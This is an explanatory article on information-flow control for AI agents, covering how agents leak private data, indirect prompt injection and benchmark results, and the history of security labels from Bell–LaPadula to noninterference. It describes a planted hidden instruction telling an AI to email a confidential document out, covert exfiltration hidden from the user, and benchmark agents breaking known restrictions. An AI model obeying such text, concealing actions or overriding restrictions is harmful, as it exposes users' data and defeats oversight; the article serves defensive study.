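# Information-flow control for AI agents that hold private data and reasoning

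## What an agent holds and how it can leak

Information-flow control is a computer security technique that governs where information may go after a program has read it. The system labels each piece of data with who may read it and how much its source can be trusted. It carries these labels along as the program works and blocks any action that would send data to anyone its label excludes. Computer scientists developed the idea for military computers in the 1970s. In the last few years, researchers and companies have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, calling tools such as a file store, web browser or mail client and reading the results until they finish a task.

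An agent needs private material to be very useful. It works from instructions that its developer may want to keep hidden, reads the user's files and mail, and writes out its own reasoning. It also takes actions, many of which reach other people.

Suppose Jane, an engineer, asks her assistant to compare a confidential design document with recent public papers on the same subject and email a summary to her colleague Omar. Only Jane and Omar have permission to read the design document, while the papers are open to anyone.

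### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents work in much the same way. With Jane's request it runs like this:

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt. The prompt includes the developer's instructions (the system prompt, which users usually do not see) and descriptions of the available tools, and it ends with Jane's request.
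2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as opening the design document.
3. The software carries out the call and appends the result, here the text of the document, to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which asks for a web search, then for a paper, then for another, and at last for an email to Omar. When the model returns a message for Jane in place of a tool call, the turn ends.

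To open a file or send an email, a model outputs text requesting the action, and the surrounding application decides whether to carry it out, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). This lets developers check each request before the application acts on it, without relying on the model's judgement.

The context is all the text the model receives at one step, and it mostly grows. In Codex, each new prompt within a turn begins with the entire previous prompt, and a follow-up message from the user is sent with the conversation's history. So the design document that Jane's agent opened at the start is still in the context when the model writes the email, along with everything the agent has fetched from the web. The context has a maximum length, so when a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items,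 including an encrypted record meant to preserve the model's understanding of what came before. This saves space but can't be relied on to remove a secret.

### What builds up in the context

| Material | How it gets there | In Jane's case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer writes it in advance | The assistant's house rules and its list of tools |
| Request | The user types it | Omar's name and the subject of the project |
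| Files and mail | The agent opens them | The design document, and anything the agent reads while looking for it |
| Other tool results | The software appends them after each call | Search results, the papers, Omar's address |
| Memory | The agent saved it in an earlier session | A note about another of Jane's projects |
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it before a reply or a tool call | A working comparison of the design with the published methods |

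People disagree about which of these are secrets. Costa and colleagues assume that the system prompt and tool descriptions are public, but a developer who wants to hide them would reject that assumption. The reasoning trace is easy to forget because it looks like scratch paper. In Jane's case, it may describe the confidential part of the design more plainly than the design document does. Codex also feeds reasoning items back into the next model call along with the tool results.

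The data stores that supply an agent's context differ considerably in how well they restrict access. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys research on agent privacy by the kind of data an agent touches. A database can restrict which rows each user can read. A spreadsheet or a log usually has no such rules, so an agent that can open the file can read all of it. A database's column names also reveal what an organisation records about people. The relevance scores from a search index built over private documents can reveal whether a particular document is in the index. A fact that an agent stores in memory during one session can surface in a later session with a different user.

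Agents also collect material that nobody meant to give them. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file, read all the variables stored on the computer instead, and exposed live passwords.

### The ways out

A plain chatbot has one main exit, its reply, which a filter can guard. An agent has many more. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) counts seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, the arguments an agent passes to a tool, the data the tool returns, shared memory, logs, and files the agent leaves behind. A sink is any action that lets someone outside the agent observe information, such as sending an email or commenting in a shared file.

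A hospital scheduling system prompted *AgentLeak*. One agent returned an appointment confirmation that would have passed any inspection of the output, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran five models through 1,000 scenarios and found data that the task did not require in 68.8% of the messages between agents, compared with 27.2% of the final outputs. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The larger figure also includes data that went no further than another agent in the same system. Sharing data this way is careless, and it matters if someone later reads the logs, but it is different from disclosing the data to an outsider.

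An agent can leak private data by requesting a web address. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, a web address can carry data as well as a destination, and websites commonly log every address that visitors request. An attacker who gets an agent to load a web address with a document title or the user's home address added to it can read that data in the logs. The user may notice nothing, because software often loads addresses in the background to display an image or preview a link. A list of trusted sites gives only partial protection, since many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* extends precautions against such leaks to searches, page visits and bookmarks. Simpler tools can leak data too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several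 universities, describes an attack in which a coding agent used a network test command to send out secrets inside the lookup that translates a site's name into a numerical address.

Jane's assistant could leak information this way even if nobody attacks it. If the model pastes a distinctive phrase from the design document into a search engine, the search company receives that phrase before Omar gets his summary.

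An agent can disclose private information through its actions as well as its text. Clicking a filter for a medical diet, for example, tells a shop about the customer just as a written sentence would. *SPILLage* (2026) compared the two kinds of disclosure in 1,080 web-agent runs on live shopping sites and found that disclosure through actions was five times as common. Removing irrelevant personal details before the agent started also raised its task success by up to 17.9%, so protecting privacy does not always make an agent less useful.

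The same reply can be harmless or a leak, depending on who reads it. Jane may see everything in her own document, but a customer-service agent with that document in its context could reveal it to the public.

### Hidden instructions and honest mistakes

One of the papers Jane's assistant downloads contains a line in white type on a white page. The line instructs any AI system reading the paper to email the design document to an address outside the company. Jane would never see the line, but the assistant receives it as ordinary text in the same context as her request, and the assistant has a working email tool.

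In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the agent plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it for interview. He traces the weakness to how language models work. Database software can keep commands and data apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a form will run as a command. A language model has only a sequence of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, but the marks are more text for the model to interpret. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the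 problem, and advises designers to limit the damage that can be done by a model that follows planted instructions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition, run by the security firm Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts at such attacks against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition also rewarded hiding the attack from the user, since users tend to look only at the final response. For example, Jane's assistant could send the design document to the attacker, send the summary to Omar, and truthfully report only that Omar's summary is on its way.

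Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on an outside benchmark for these attacks. Even a low success rate leaves some risk, because an attacker who hides a line in a public paper gets another try with every agent that opens it.

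An agent that resisted every injection could still leak data without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an injected instruction can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. In its example, a user named Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. A helpful agent with both messages in its context may give Marco the figures in its reply.

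Tests without any attacker suggest that this is not rare. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 ordinary office requests in simulated workplaces, five times each. In one task, a manager wanted to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, but the whole company could see the calendar, so a descriptive title would reveal the problem to everyone. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm on all five attempts in 72.7% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%. The harms included careless deletions and unauthorised changes as well as disclosures, but where the request itself was unobjectionable, all four models tested did worse at communication than at handling files. In half of the tasks it failed, GPT-6 Astra found the relevant restriction in the workplace records and broke it anyway.

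*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested only disclosure, using 15 agents and 117 scenarios. Twelve of the agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Doing the task well did not prevent leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information most often, in 96.6% of cases, and also leaked most often, in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7%. Both teams selected scenarios in which other models had already failed, so neither set of figures estimates how often agents leak in daily use, and Goel and Gurevych say that theirs are for ranking agents. The gap between the best and worst agents is still hard to dismiss, as is the fact that even the best agent leaked in some scenarios.

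### Reading a secret and passing it on

Access control decides whether an agent may read a file or use a tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likens it to a gate that either allows or refuses a request. An organisation may base this decision on a person's role, for instance, or the purpose of the request. Information-flow control governs where information may go once the agent has access to it.

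Suppose Jane's company relies on gates alone. The agent needs the design document to make the comparison, the web to find the papers, and mail to reach Omar, so refusing any of these permissions would block the task. Jane is entitled to all three, and they are also enough to carry out the theft.

An administrator could narrow the last permission so that the agent can write only to Omar. This sensible precaution would stop the hidden instruction in this case, but not leaks through the search engine or the image that loads in the background. It also requires someone to know the recipients in advance, so it fails when Jane asks the agent to send the summary to whoever commented on the last draft. And it would block harmless mail, such as a list of the public papers sent to anyone else.

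Whether an email is safe depends on what went into it and who will receive it. The restriction therefore has to follow the design document's contents, so that anything drawing on the document reaches only people who may read it. Under that rule, the summary can go to Omar but not to the outside address. The rule applies whether the request to send came from a hidden instruction or a mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for applying such rules regardless of cause, including when a model pursues aims of its own.

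Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced protection. It is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both secrets that emerge when an agent combines harmless-looking pieces and secrets that someone can infer over a whole session. They ranked the mechanisms by what each is designed to cover and did not test them against one another.

The rule is hard to apply because Omar's summary is new text. The model wrote it with the design document, several papers and a hidden instruction in its context, and the summary might not repeat a sentence from any of them. A filter that searched outgoing mail for the document's wording would then find nothing, even though a competitor who obtained the summary could learn a great deal about the design.

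## 1969 to 2016: rules for programs, trust in people

Military computer centres faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, with ordinary programs in place of language models. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) explains that few defence organisations could afford a separate computer for each level of secrecy, so people with different security clearances had to share. At first they took turns, and security officers worried that one group might leave Top Secret material behind in memory or on a disk. Time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once, made the security problem harder. In October 1967 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force to recommend safeguards, and RAND published the task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, in 1970.

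File permissions alone could not control what happened to a file's contents after someone read them. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example. Tom wants Dick, but not Harry, to read his confidential file, PRIVATE, so he gives read permission to Dick alone. But Dick can copy the contents into a new file, and because he created the copy, he can let Harry read it. As long as Dick keeps the copy up to date, Harry can effectively read PRIVATE.

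This can happen even if Dick would never betray Tom. Suppose Dick uses a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor does everything Dick wants, but it also copies PRIVATE in the background and gives Harry permission to read the copy. It runs with Dick's permissions, so it passes every check. Software like this is called a Trojan horse. The hidden line in the paper that Jane's assistant downloaded acts much like Harry's editor.

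Tom's permissions are discretionary, which means that the owner of a file decides who may read it. Nothing restricts what a reader's programs then do with the contents. Sandhu considers it hardly practical for an organisation to insist that all its software be free of Trojan horses. The alternative is a mandatory control, a rule that the system applies to every program and that neither users nor their programs can switch off.

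### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, took the side of a customer who hands data to a program that someone else wrote, which he called a service. If the service gives wrong answers, the customer at least has the answers as evidence. If it passes the data to its owner, the customer will usually never know. The confinement problem is how to run any such program so that it can send information to nobody but its caller. Lampson listed the escape routes he could think of:

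- The service remembers the data and hands it over the next time its owner calls.
- It writes the data to a file that its owner can read, perhaps a temporary one that soon disappears.
- It sends a message to a program that its owner is running.
- It encodes a few bits in the bill.
- It opens and closes a file in a pattern that another program can detect.
- It varies how hard it works the machine, and another program measures the effect.

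In the fifth case, a service that can only read files can still send a message of any length, one bit at a time. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service opens an agreed file for reading to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, and learns the bit from whether the attempt fails. Two more files keep the programs synchronized, one to signal that a bit is ready and the other to confirm that it has arrived.

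Lampson sorted the routes into storage channels, such as files; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, which were not meant to carry information, such as the load on the system. He then looked for rules that would close them. One was that a confined program must keep no memory between calls, which an assistant with saved notes would break. A program that never called another would also be safe, but it could not use the operating system. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call programs that the customer trusts, and required any other program it calls to be confined too.

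For the two remaining channels, the bill and the system load, Lampson proposed that the customer determine in advance what goes into the channel. The customer can work out the bill from a published price list, for instance, and the operating system can hold the program to an agreed load by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. This might be inefficient, so a customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how many bits get out. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in an even moderately complex system.

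### Labels and the join

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) supplied the mathematics for labels. In her model, the labels are security classes. The flow relation A → B means that information in class A may move into class B, and the join A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from information in both A and B.

The smallest useful example has two classes, L (low, or public) and H (high, or confidential). Every flow is allowed except from H to L. The join of two classes is H unless both are L, so a report that draws on nine public papers and one confidential memo is confidential.

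Denning showed that the classes form a lattice, a mathematical structure in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, if they meet four conditions:

1. There are finitely many classes.
2. The flow relation is a partial order. Information may always stay in its own class. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, since a ban on copying directly from A to C would achieve nothing when a program could go through B. If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same class, because two labels with identical permissions would be redundant.
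3. There is a lowest class, whose contents may flow anywhere. Sandhu's example is the version number of the operating system.
4. The join is the least upper bound. A and B can each flow into A ⊕ B, and if both can flow into some class C, then A ⊕ B can flow into C as well.

Denning justified these conditions by looking at what programs can do. Suppose a system allowed the calculation c := a + b but prohibited the copy c := a. A program could set b to zero, and the addition would then copy a into c. The label on the result must therefore be at least as strict as the label on each input.

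With more than two classes, labels can separate kinds of information as well as degrees of secrecy. Denning's example is a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of these categories and the join of two labels is the union of their sets. Military labels pair a set of categories with a level. In Sandhu's example, the join of Top Secret with category A and Secret with category B is Top Secret with categories A and B. The number of possible labels grows quickly, but organisations use few of them. Sandhu reports a lattice based on military practice whose four levels and eight categories allow 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use.

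A label can also list people. Write R(a) for the set of people allowed to read a piece of data a. Information may flow from a to b when everyone in R(b) is also in R(a), and the join is the intersection R(a) ∩ R(b), since only someone cleared for both ingredients may read the mixture. The lowest class is "everyone" and the highest is "nobody". For Jane's summary, the calculation is:

{Jane, Omar} ∩ everyone = {Jane, Omar}

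The email to Omar may go out. Now suppose the assistant, while looking for the design document, also opened a budget note that only Jane and her manager Lena may read:

{Jane, Omar} ∩ {Jane, Lena} = {Jane}

Omar is no longer allowed to receive the summary, even if it contains nothing about the budget, because the join depends on what went into a text and not on how much of it appears in the result. The join can also be too lenient. The join of L with L is always L, so two public facts combine into a public result, however revealing they are together. To protect a combination, someone has to give the pieces different labels beforehand. Denning describes a database with names in one class and salaries in another, which lets the system control the pairing of a name with a salary more strictly than either list.

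### The high-water mark

A label can be fixed, like the clearance of a user, or it can change with what an object contains. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), described an early system with changing labels, built for an IBM 360 and meant for classified work. Each session, or job, kept a running record of the most sensitive material it had touched. When the job opened a file f, the system updated the record:

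new level = max(old level, level of f)

new categories = old categories ∪ categories of f

The record began at the lowest level with no categories. Any file the job created took its label from the record. Weissman called the record the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves in a bathtub. The mark could not exceed the job's clearance, which was the lower of the user's clearance and the terminal's. For example, a job run by a Top Secret user at a Secret terminal had Secret clearance.

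The mark never falls during a session. If a clerk opens a Secret report and later types up a lunch rota in the same session, the rota is Secret. Weissman acknowledged that the scheme tended to overclassify files created late in a job but rarely gave a file too low a label. ADEPT-50 therefore suited security officers, who feared underclassified files, more than operations staff, who feared a flood of overclassified ones.

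ADEPT-50 also had reader sets, which Weissman called franchises. A file's owner could use one to name the people with a need to know. But the system did not combine the franchises of the files a job had read. A new file began with its creator as the only authorised user, and Weissman saw no need to keep a history of franchises.

Denning found a more serious gap. The high-water mark labelled new files correctly. But going by Weissman's description, a job with Top Secret clearance could write to an existing file with a lower label whatever it had already read, so it could copy Top Secret data into an unclassified file.

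### Read down, write up

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s, closed this gap with a rule for writing. Their model distinguishes users from subjects. In Sandhu's account, a user is a person, and a subject is a running program that acts for one user. A user can have many subjects with different labels. When John, who has Top Secret clearance, logs in at the Secret level, he is still a Top Secret user, but the programs he starts are Secret subjects.

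Let λ(s) be the label of a subject s and λ(o) the label of an object o, such as a file. The sign ≥ means "at least as high as", or in a lattice with categories, that information may flow from the label on the right to the label on the left. Sandhu gives the two rules as follows:

- **Simple-security property:** s can read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- **\*-property** (pronounced "star property"): s can write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

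A program may therefore read at or below its own level and write at or above it. If program s reads file a and writes file b, then λ(a) ≤ λ(s) ≤ λ(b), so b is at least as secret as a. This holds whatever the program does between reading and writing, so nobody needs to inspect its code. Ordinary permissions still apply, so Tom can refuse access to someone whose clearance would allow it.

Suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearance, Harry has none, and PRIVATE is a Secret file. If Dick runs Harry's editor as a Secret subject, the editor can read PRIVATE, but any copy it makes will be Secret or higher, so Harry cannot open it. If he runs it as an Unclassified subject, it cannot read PRIVATE. The attack fails in both cases. If Harry also had Secret clearance, however, the rules would not help, because they only prevent flows between different labels. Tom would need a label that separated him and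 Dick from Harry, such as a category or a reader set.

Under the \*-property, an Unclassified program may write to a Secret file that it cannot read, and so could damage it. Some versions of the model prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level.

The reading rule applies to both people and programs, but the writing rule applies only to programs. Nobody may look at a document above their clearance. A Secret user may write an Unclassified document, on the assumption that the user will put only Unclassified information in it. Sandhu's reason is that "human users are trusted not to leak information." Programs are not trusted in this way because they may contain a Trojan horse. A Secret user who wants to write an Unclassified document must therefore log in as an Unclassified subject.

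In that session, none of the user's programs can open a Secret file. The model doesn't stop the user from remembering what was in the Secret files read yesterday and typing it into the document. For people, the defence establishment relied on individual investigations before granting a clearance and on laws that punished those who betrayed secrets. Cryptosmith notes that some people argued against any rule on writing down because no cleared user would dare break the Espionage Act. That argument fails because an honest user can run a Trojan horse without knowing it. An AI agent counts as a subject in this model, but the person it works for is still exempt.

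Bell–LaPadula became the best-known model of multilevel security, but according to Cryptosmith, it led to few successful systems. Developers struggled to build mechanisms that worked reliably, and some important defence applications needed to move information to lower security levels, which the \*-property prohibits.

### Biba and integrity

Bell–LaPadula protects secrets but does not stop bad data from corrupting good data. In a payroll system, Sandhu explains, confidentiality means that employees cannot look up the boss's salary, and integrity means that they cannot change their own. Kenneth Biba proposed handling integrity with similar rules. Let ω be an integrity label, with the most trusted data at the top:

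- **Simple-integrity property:** s can read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- **Integrity \*-property:** s can write o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Under Biba's rules, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to objects no more trustworthy, so unreliable information can never reach a reliable file. These are the Bell–LaPadula rules with the inequalities reversed. Sandhu points out that putting low integrity at the top of the lattice turns Biba's rules into Bell–LaPadula's, so a system that can enforce one set can enforce the other.

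A single label should not do both jobs, because the two sets of rules would then let a program read and write only at exactly its own level. The usual solution is a pair of labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. The join takes the stricter of each:

(private, trusted) ⊕ (public, untrusted) = (private, untrusted)

Jane's design document has the first label and a paper from the web has the second. Once both are in the assistant's context, the context gets the join of the two labels, which means that outsiders should not see it and may have tampered with it.

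Integrity labels have a limit that confidentiality labels do not. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) observe in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that a program can damage integrity without interacting with the outside world, simply by computing incorrectly. Biba's labels show where data came from, so wrong figures from a trusted source with a bug still carry a high label.

Steven Lipner tried the combined model on an ordinary data-processing department. He needed nine of the 192 labels that his levels and categories allowed. He also needed an exception to the \*-property so that system-control programs could write to lower levels. Sandhu considers such exceptions necessary for this kind of application.

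### Covert channels

The Bell–LaPadula rules govern files and other objects that programs use to share data, but not a program's side effects. In Sandhu's example, a Secret program takes up a lot of memory to signal a one and releases it to signal a zero. An Unclassified program then requests a lot of memory and learns the bit from whether the system grants the request. Other programs add noise to the signal, but standard error-correcting codes can handle it. Sandhu says such channels could carry several million bits per second in systems where nobody has tried to reduce them.

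Even changing a file's label can leak information. If a Secret program raises an Unclassified file to Secret, Unclassified programs can no longer see the file, and they can infer something from its disappearance. Bell–LaPadula systems therefore usually fix labels permanently, or let a program raise a file's label only when the program's own label equals the file's current one.

Lipner examined Lampson's problem in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, because the \*-property covers storage once designers have identified every object. He found covert channels harder to close. To hide timing, the system would have to show each program a virtual clock that depended only on the program's own activity, which would slow the machine unreasonably. Even then it might not work,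 because users could still measure real time with their watches.

Sabelfeld and Myers list other such channels. A program can reveal a secret through whether it finishes, how long it takes, how often it gives each possible answer, or how much electricity it uses. Which of these matter depends on what an attacker can observe. Power consumption matters for a smart card, for example, because the card draws its electricity from a terminal that may belong to the attacker. A claim that a system keeps secrets therefore means little unless it specifies what an attacker can observe.

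### Explicit and implicit flows

A program can also leak information through its logic. Denning distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones. An explicit flow occurs when a program copies a value, or something computed from it, into another variable. An implicit flow occurs when whether the program performs an action depends on a secret. In the statement "if a = 0 then b := c", data flows explicitly from c to b when the program makes the assignment. Information about a flows to b even if the program skips the assignment, because anyone who knows what b was before can tell from its value afterward whether the assignment took place.

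Even a simple program can leak an entire secret without directly copying it into the variable that holds the answer. An example in Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* starts with an array of zeros and puts a one at the position whose number equals the secret. It then searches the array for the one, and the position it finds is the secret.

Implicit flows cause trouble for systems that update labels as a program runs. Denning illustrates this with a three-line program by J. S. Fenton. Here a is secret, and b and c begin with the label L:

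```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

The system follows a sensible policy. Whenever the program assigns a value inside an "if", the variable takes on the label of the condition.

| Step | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | b and c are false, both L | b and c are false, both L |
| Line 2 | No assignment; c stays false, L | c becomes true, H |
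| Line 3 | b becomes true, and stays L because c is L | No assignment; b stays false, L |
| Result | b is true, L | b is false, L |

At the end, b always equals a, but b's label is always L. The system raised a label only when an assignment ran, so the program leaked the secret through the assignments it skipped.

Denning discusses two repairs. Fenton, and separately Gat and Saal, proposed that after an "if" ends, any variable whose label rose inside it should return to its earlier value and label. Denning preferred to have the compiler add instructions before the program runs, so that the label of c rises whether or not the assignment happens. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a blunter method that treats the whole process as secret once it has tested a secret value. This is safe, but labels creep upwards until the system marks most results as too sensitive for their intended use. Sabelfeld and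 Myers thought this label creep made such systems too restrictive to be generally useful.

A compiler can do better because it can examine the branches that a given run does not take. In 1977, *Certification of programs for secure information flow*, by Dorothy and Peter Denning, described a procedure that most compilers could include to prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential inputs. Later researchers built the same idea into type systems, the part of a programming language that rejects mistakes such as adding a number to a name. The type checker gives the code inside an "if" the label of the condition and rejects any assignment there to a variable with a lower label. After the "if", the label can drop again because the program reaches the next line whatever the secret was.

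Checking in advance also removes a leak that run-time checks can create. A program might break the rules on purpose whenever a secret bit is 1, and its owner could then recover the secret from the log of blocked operations. Certification prevents this by rejecting such a program before it runs. But this method needs source code that shows every branch, and a language model's decisions are not written out that way.

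### Noninterference

The rules so far describe mechanisms. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the result that a mechanism should achieve. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes on their paper, presents the system as a machine that takes commands from users and produces outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands would make no difference to what the second group sees. For every sequence of commands w and every user u in the second group:

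output(w, u) = output(w without the first group's commands, u)

For a single program, the usual version compares two runs. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), state it as follows. Let m₁ and m₂ be two possible starting contents of the computer's memory. Write m₁ =_L m₂ if they agree on every public variable, though they may differ on the secret ones. A program c satisfies noninterference if, for all such m₁ and m₂:

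m₁ =_L m₂ implies output(c, m₁) = output(c, m₂)

This definition compares only runs that finish. A program meets it if changing the secrets, while keeping everything public the same, never changes what an outsider observes. Fenton's program fails if it prints `b`, since it prints different things when `a` is true and when `a` is false. A program that sorts a secret list and then prints "done" passes. The definition does not mention labels or copying, so it covers implicit flows as well as explicit ones. Watching a single run is not enough to tell whether a program meets the definition, because the definition compares runs.

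Noninterference and Bell–LaPadula each forbid some things the other allows. According to Purdue University's comparison, Bell–LaPadula is generally weaker because it does not stop covert channels. But it is stricter when an Unclassified user orders the system to copy one Secret file into another. Its reading rule would refuse the order, while noninterference allows it because no Unclassified user learns anything from the copy.

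This property is so strong that useful programs violate it. Portland State University's *Information-flow Security* gives the example of a login screen. Whether the screen accepts a guess depends on the stored password, so even a wrong guess reveals a little about the secret. Sending an encrypted message also violates the property, because the encrypted text depends on the original.

### Releasing information on purpose

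Practical systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate and authorised release of data to people its label excludes. A login program may reveal whether a password guess was right, and a hospital may publish its patients' average age. Sandhu mentions a sanitiser, a trusted program that removes the sensitive parts of a document. Secret data may flow to the sanitiser, and the sanitiser's output may flow to the public, but Secret data may not flow directly to the public. This contradicts Denning's second condition, that if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. Designers therefore usually treat such releases as exceptions outside the lattice.

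Endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, means treating untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. A website that removes dangerous characters from a visitor's input before passing it to a database endorses the cleaned text. Jane would declassify the summary if she read it and approved sending it to a supplier. She would endorse an address from a web page if she checked it and told the assistant to use it.

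Every exception that lets a program release private data also gives attackers an opportunity. Suppose a company allows a program to publish the average of any list of salaries. An attacker who can choose the list will submit a list of one, and the program will reveal that person's pay while doing only what it was approved to do. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification in 2001 to prevent this. It requires that an attacker who can alter untrusted parts of the system learn no more than one who can only watch. In practice, untrusted data must not influence whether the system releases something or what it releases. Even a system meant only to protect secrecy therefore needs integrity labels, to track whose choice led to a release.

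### Floating labels

Floating-label systems revive Weissman's high-water mark and add a check on writing. The running program has one current label. When it reads something, the current label rises to the join of its old value and the label of what it read. The program can write to a destination only if information may flow there from the current label. A separate upper limit, the clearance, stops the program from reading anything too sensitive.

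This stops Fenton's program from producing its public copy of a. Testing a raises the current label to H, where it stays. If a is false, the system refuses the assignment to c on line 2. If a is true, it refuses the assignment to b on line 3. An observer who could tell which line had failed would still learn the secret.

Label creep remains a problem, so LIO, a floating-label library for the programming language Haskell, lets a program do sensitive work in a side computation. The result comes back in a sealed container with its own label. The main program can store the container or pass it on without raising its own current label, which rises only if the program reads the result. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies LIO unchanged to programs that AI agents write.

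### Explicit secrecy

Many practical tools ignore implicit flows to avoid the difficulties they cause. Taint tracking marks data from chosen sources and carries the marks along as a program copies and combines values. TaintDroid uses it to catch phone apps that send a user's location to third parties, and Perl and Ruby have it built in. It finds real faults and adds little overhead, but it does not deliver noninterference. Schoepe and colleagues found that nobody had given a general account of what it does guarantee.

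The closest was Dennis Volpano's notion of weak secrecy. Take any run of a program and write down just the assignments and outputs that it carried out, leaving out every "if" and loop. The program has weak secrecy if each such list, treated as a program of its own, satisfies noninterference. Schoepe and colleagues apply the test to a program with a secret variable h and a public variable l:

```
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2
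output l
```

One run gives the list "l := 1, output l" and the other gives "l := 2, output l". The first list always prints 1 and the second always prints 2, so each passes, but the full program's output reveals to everyone whether h is zero.

A program can also fail the test while satisfying noninterference, so neither property implies the other. For example, "if h = 0 then output h else output 0" prints 0 whatever h is, so it leaks nothing. But a run with h equal to zero gives the list "output h", which on its own would print the secret.

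Weak secrecy depends on removing lines from a program's text, which works badly for machine code. A machine-code program can read its own instructions as data, so removing some of them may change what it does. A single instruction may also both alter memory and choose what runs next. Schoepe and colleagues propose explicit secrecy, which is defined by the effects of instructions. Each step of a run is represented by a function that describes how the step changes memory and what it outputs. The property holds if the whole chain of functions reveals nothing about the secrets. Whoever applies the definition first decides which parts of the machine count as data and which as control. The guarantee covers more flows when more of the machine counts as data.

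For simple programs, explicit secrecy agrees with weak secrecy. Schoepe and colleagues proved that simplified versions of several trackers enforce explicit secrecy: those in Perl and Ruby, and the one used by BAP and BitBlaze, two tools for analysing machine code. They proved the same for a simple checker that examines programs before they run, similar to those in the app-analysis tools Andromeda and FlowDroid. The proofs cover the core methods, and the team left experiments on the complete tools to later work.

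The value of this guarantee depends on who wrote the program. A careless programmer who sends a password to a log file will probably copy it there, which taint tracking will catch, but a malicious programmer who knows about the tracker can leak it through an "if" instead. Full control of implicit flows would stop that, but this is hard in languages such as JavaScript, where a checker cannot easily predict what the untaken branches would have done. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, later described a range of methods between taint tracking and full control, along with the trade-off each makes between security and the number of harmless programs it rejects.

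An agent makes such choices whenever it picks its next tool call. Suppose Jane's assistant reads in a private message that her project will be cancelled, and therefore removes next month's project meetings from the shared calendar. The assistant hasn't violated explicit secrecy, because it copied none of the message, but her colleagues can still infer the cancellation from the missing meetings.

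## 2022 to 2024: asking the model to keep secrets, then hiding data from it

The first applications built on language models used few of these techniques. Developers put private data in the context and added an instruction telling the model what to keep secret. The system prompt for Jane's assistant might tell it never to reveal confidential documents to outsiders. No other part of the system enforces that instruction.

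*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice of asking models to keep secrets to around the release of GPT-3.5, when developers noticed that an extra line in the system prompt sometimes prevented leaks. One early line said that web browsing was disabled, and attackers soon learned to override it by saying that browsing was enabled. Users also persuaded models to recite their system prompts.

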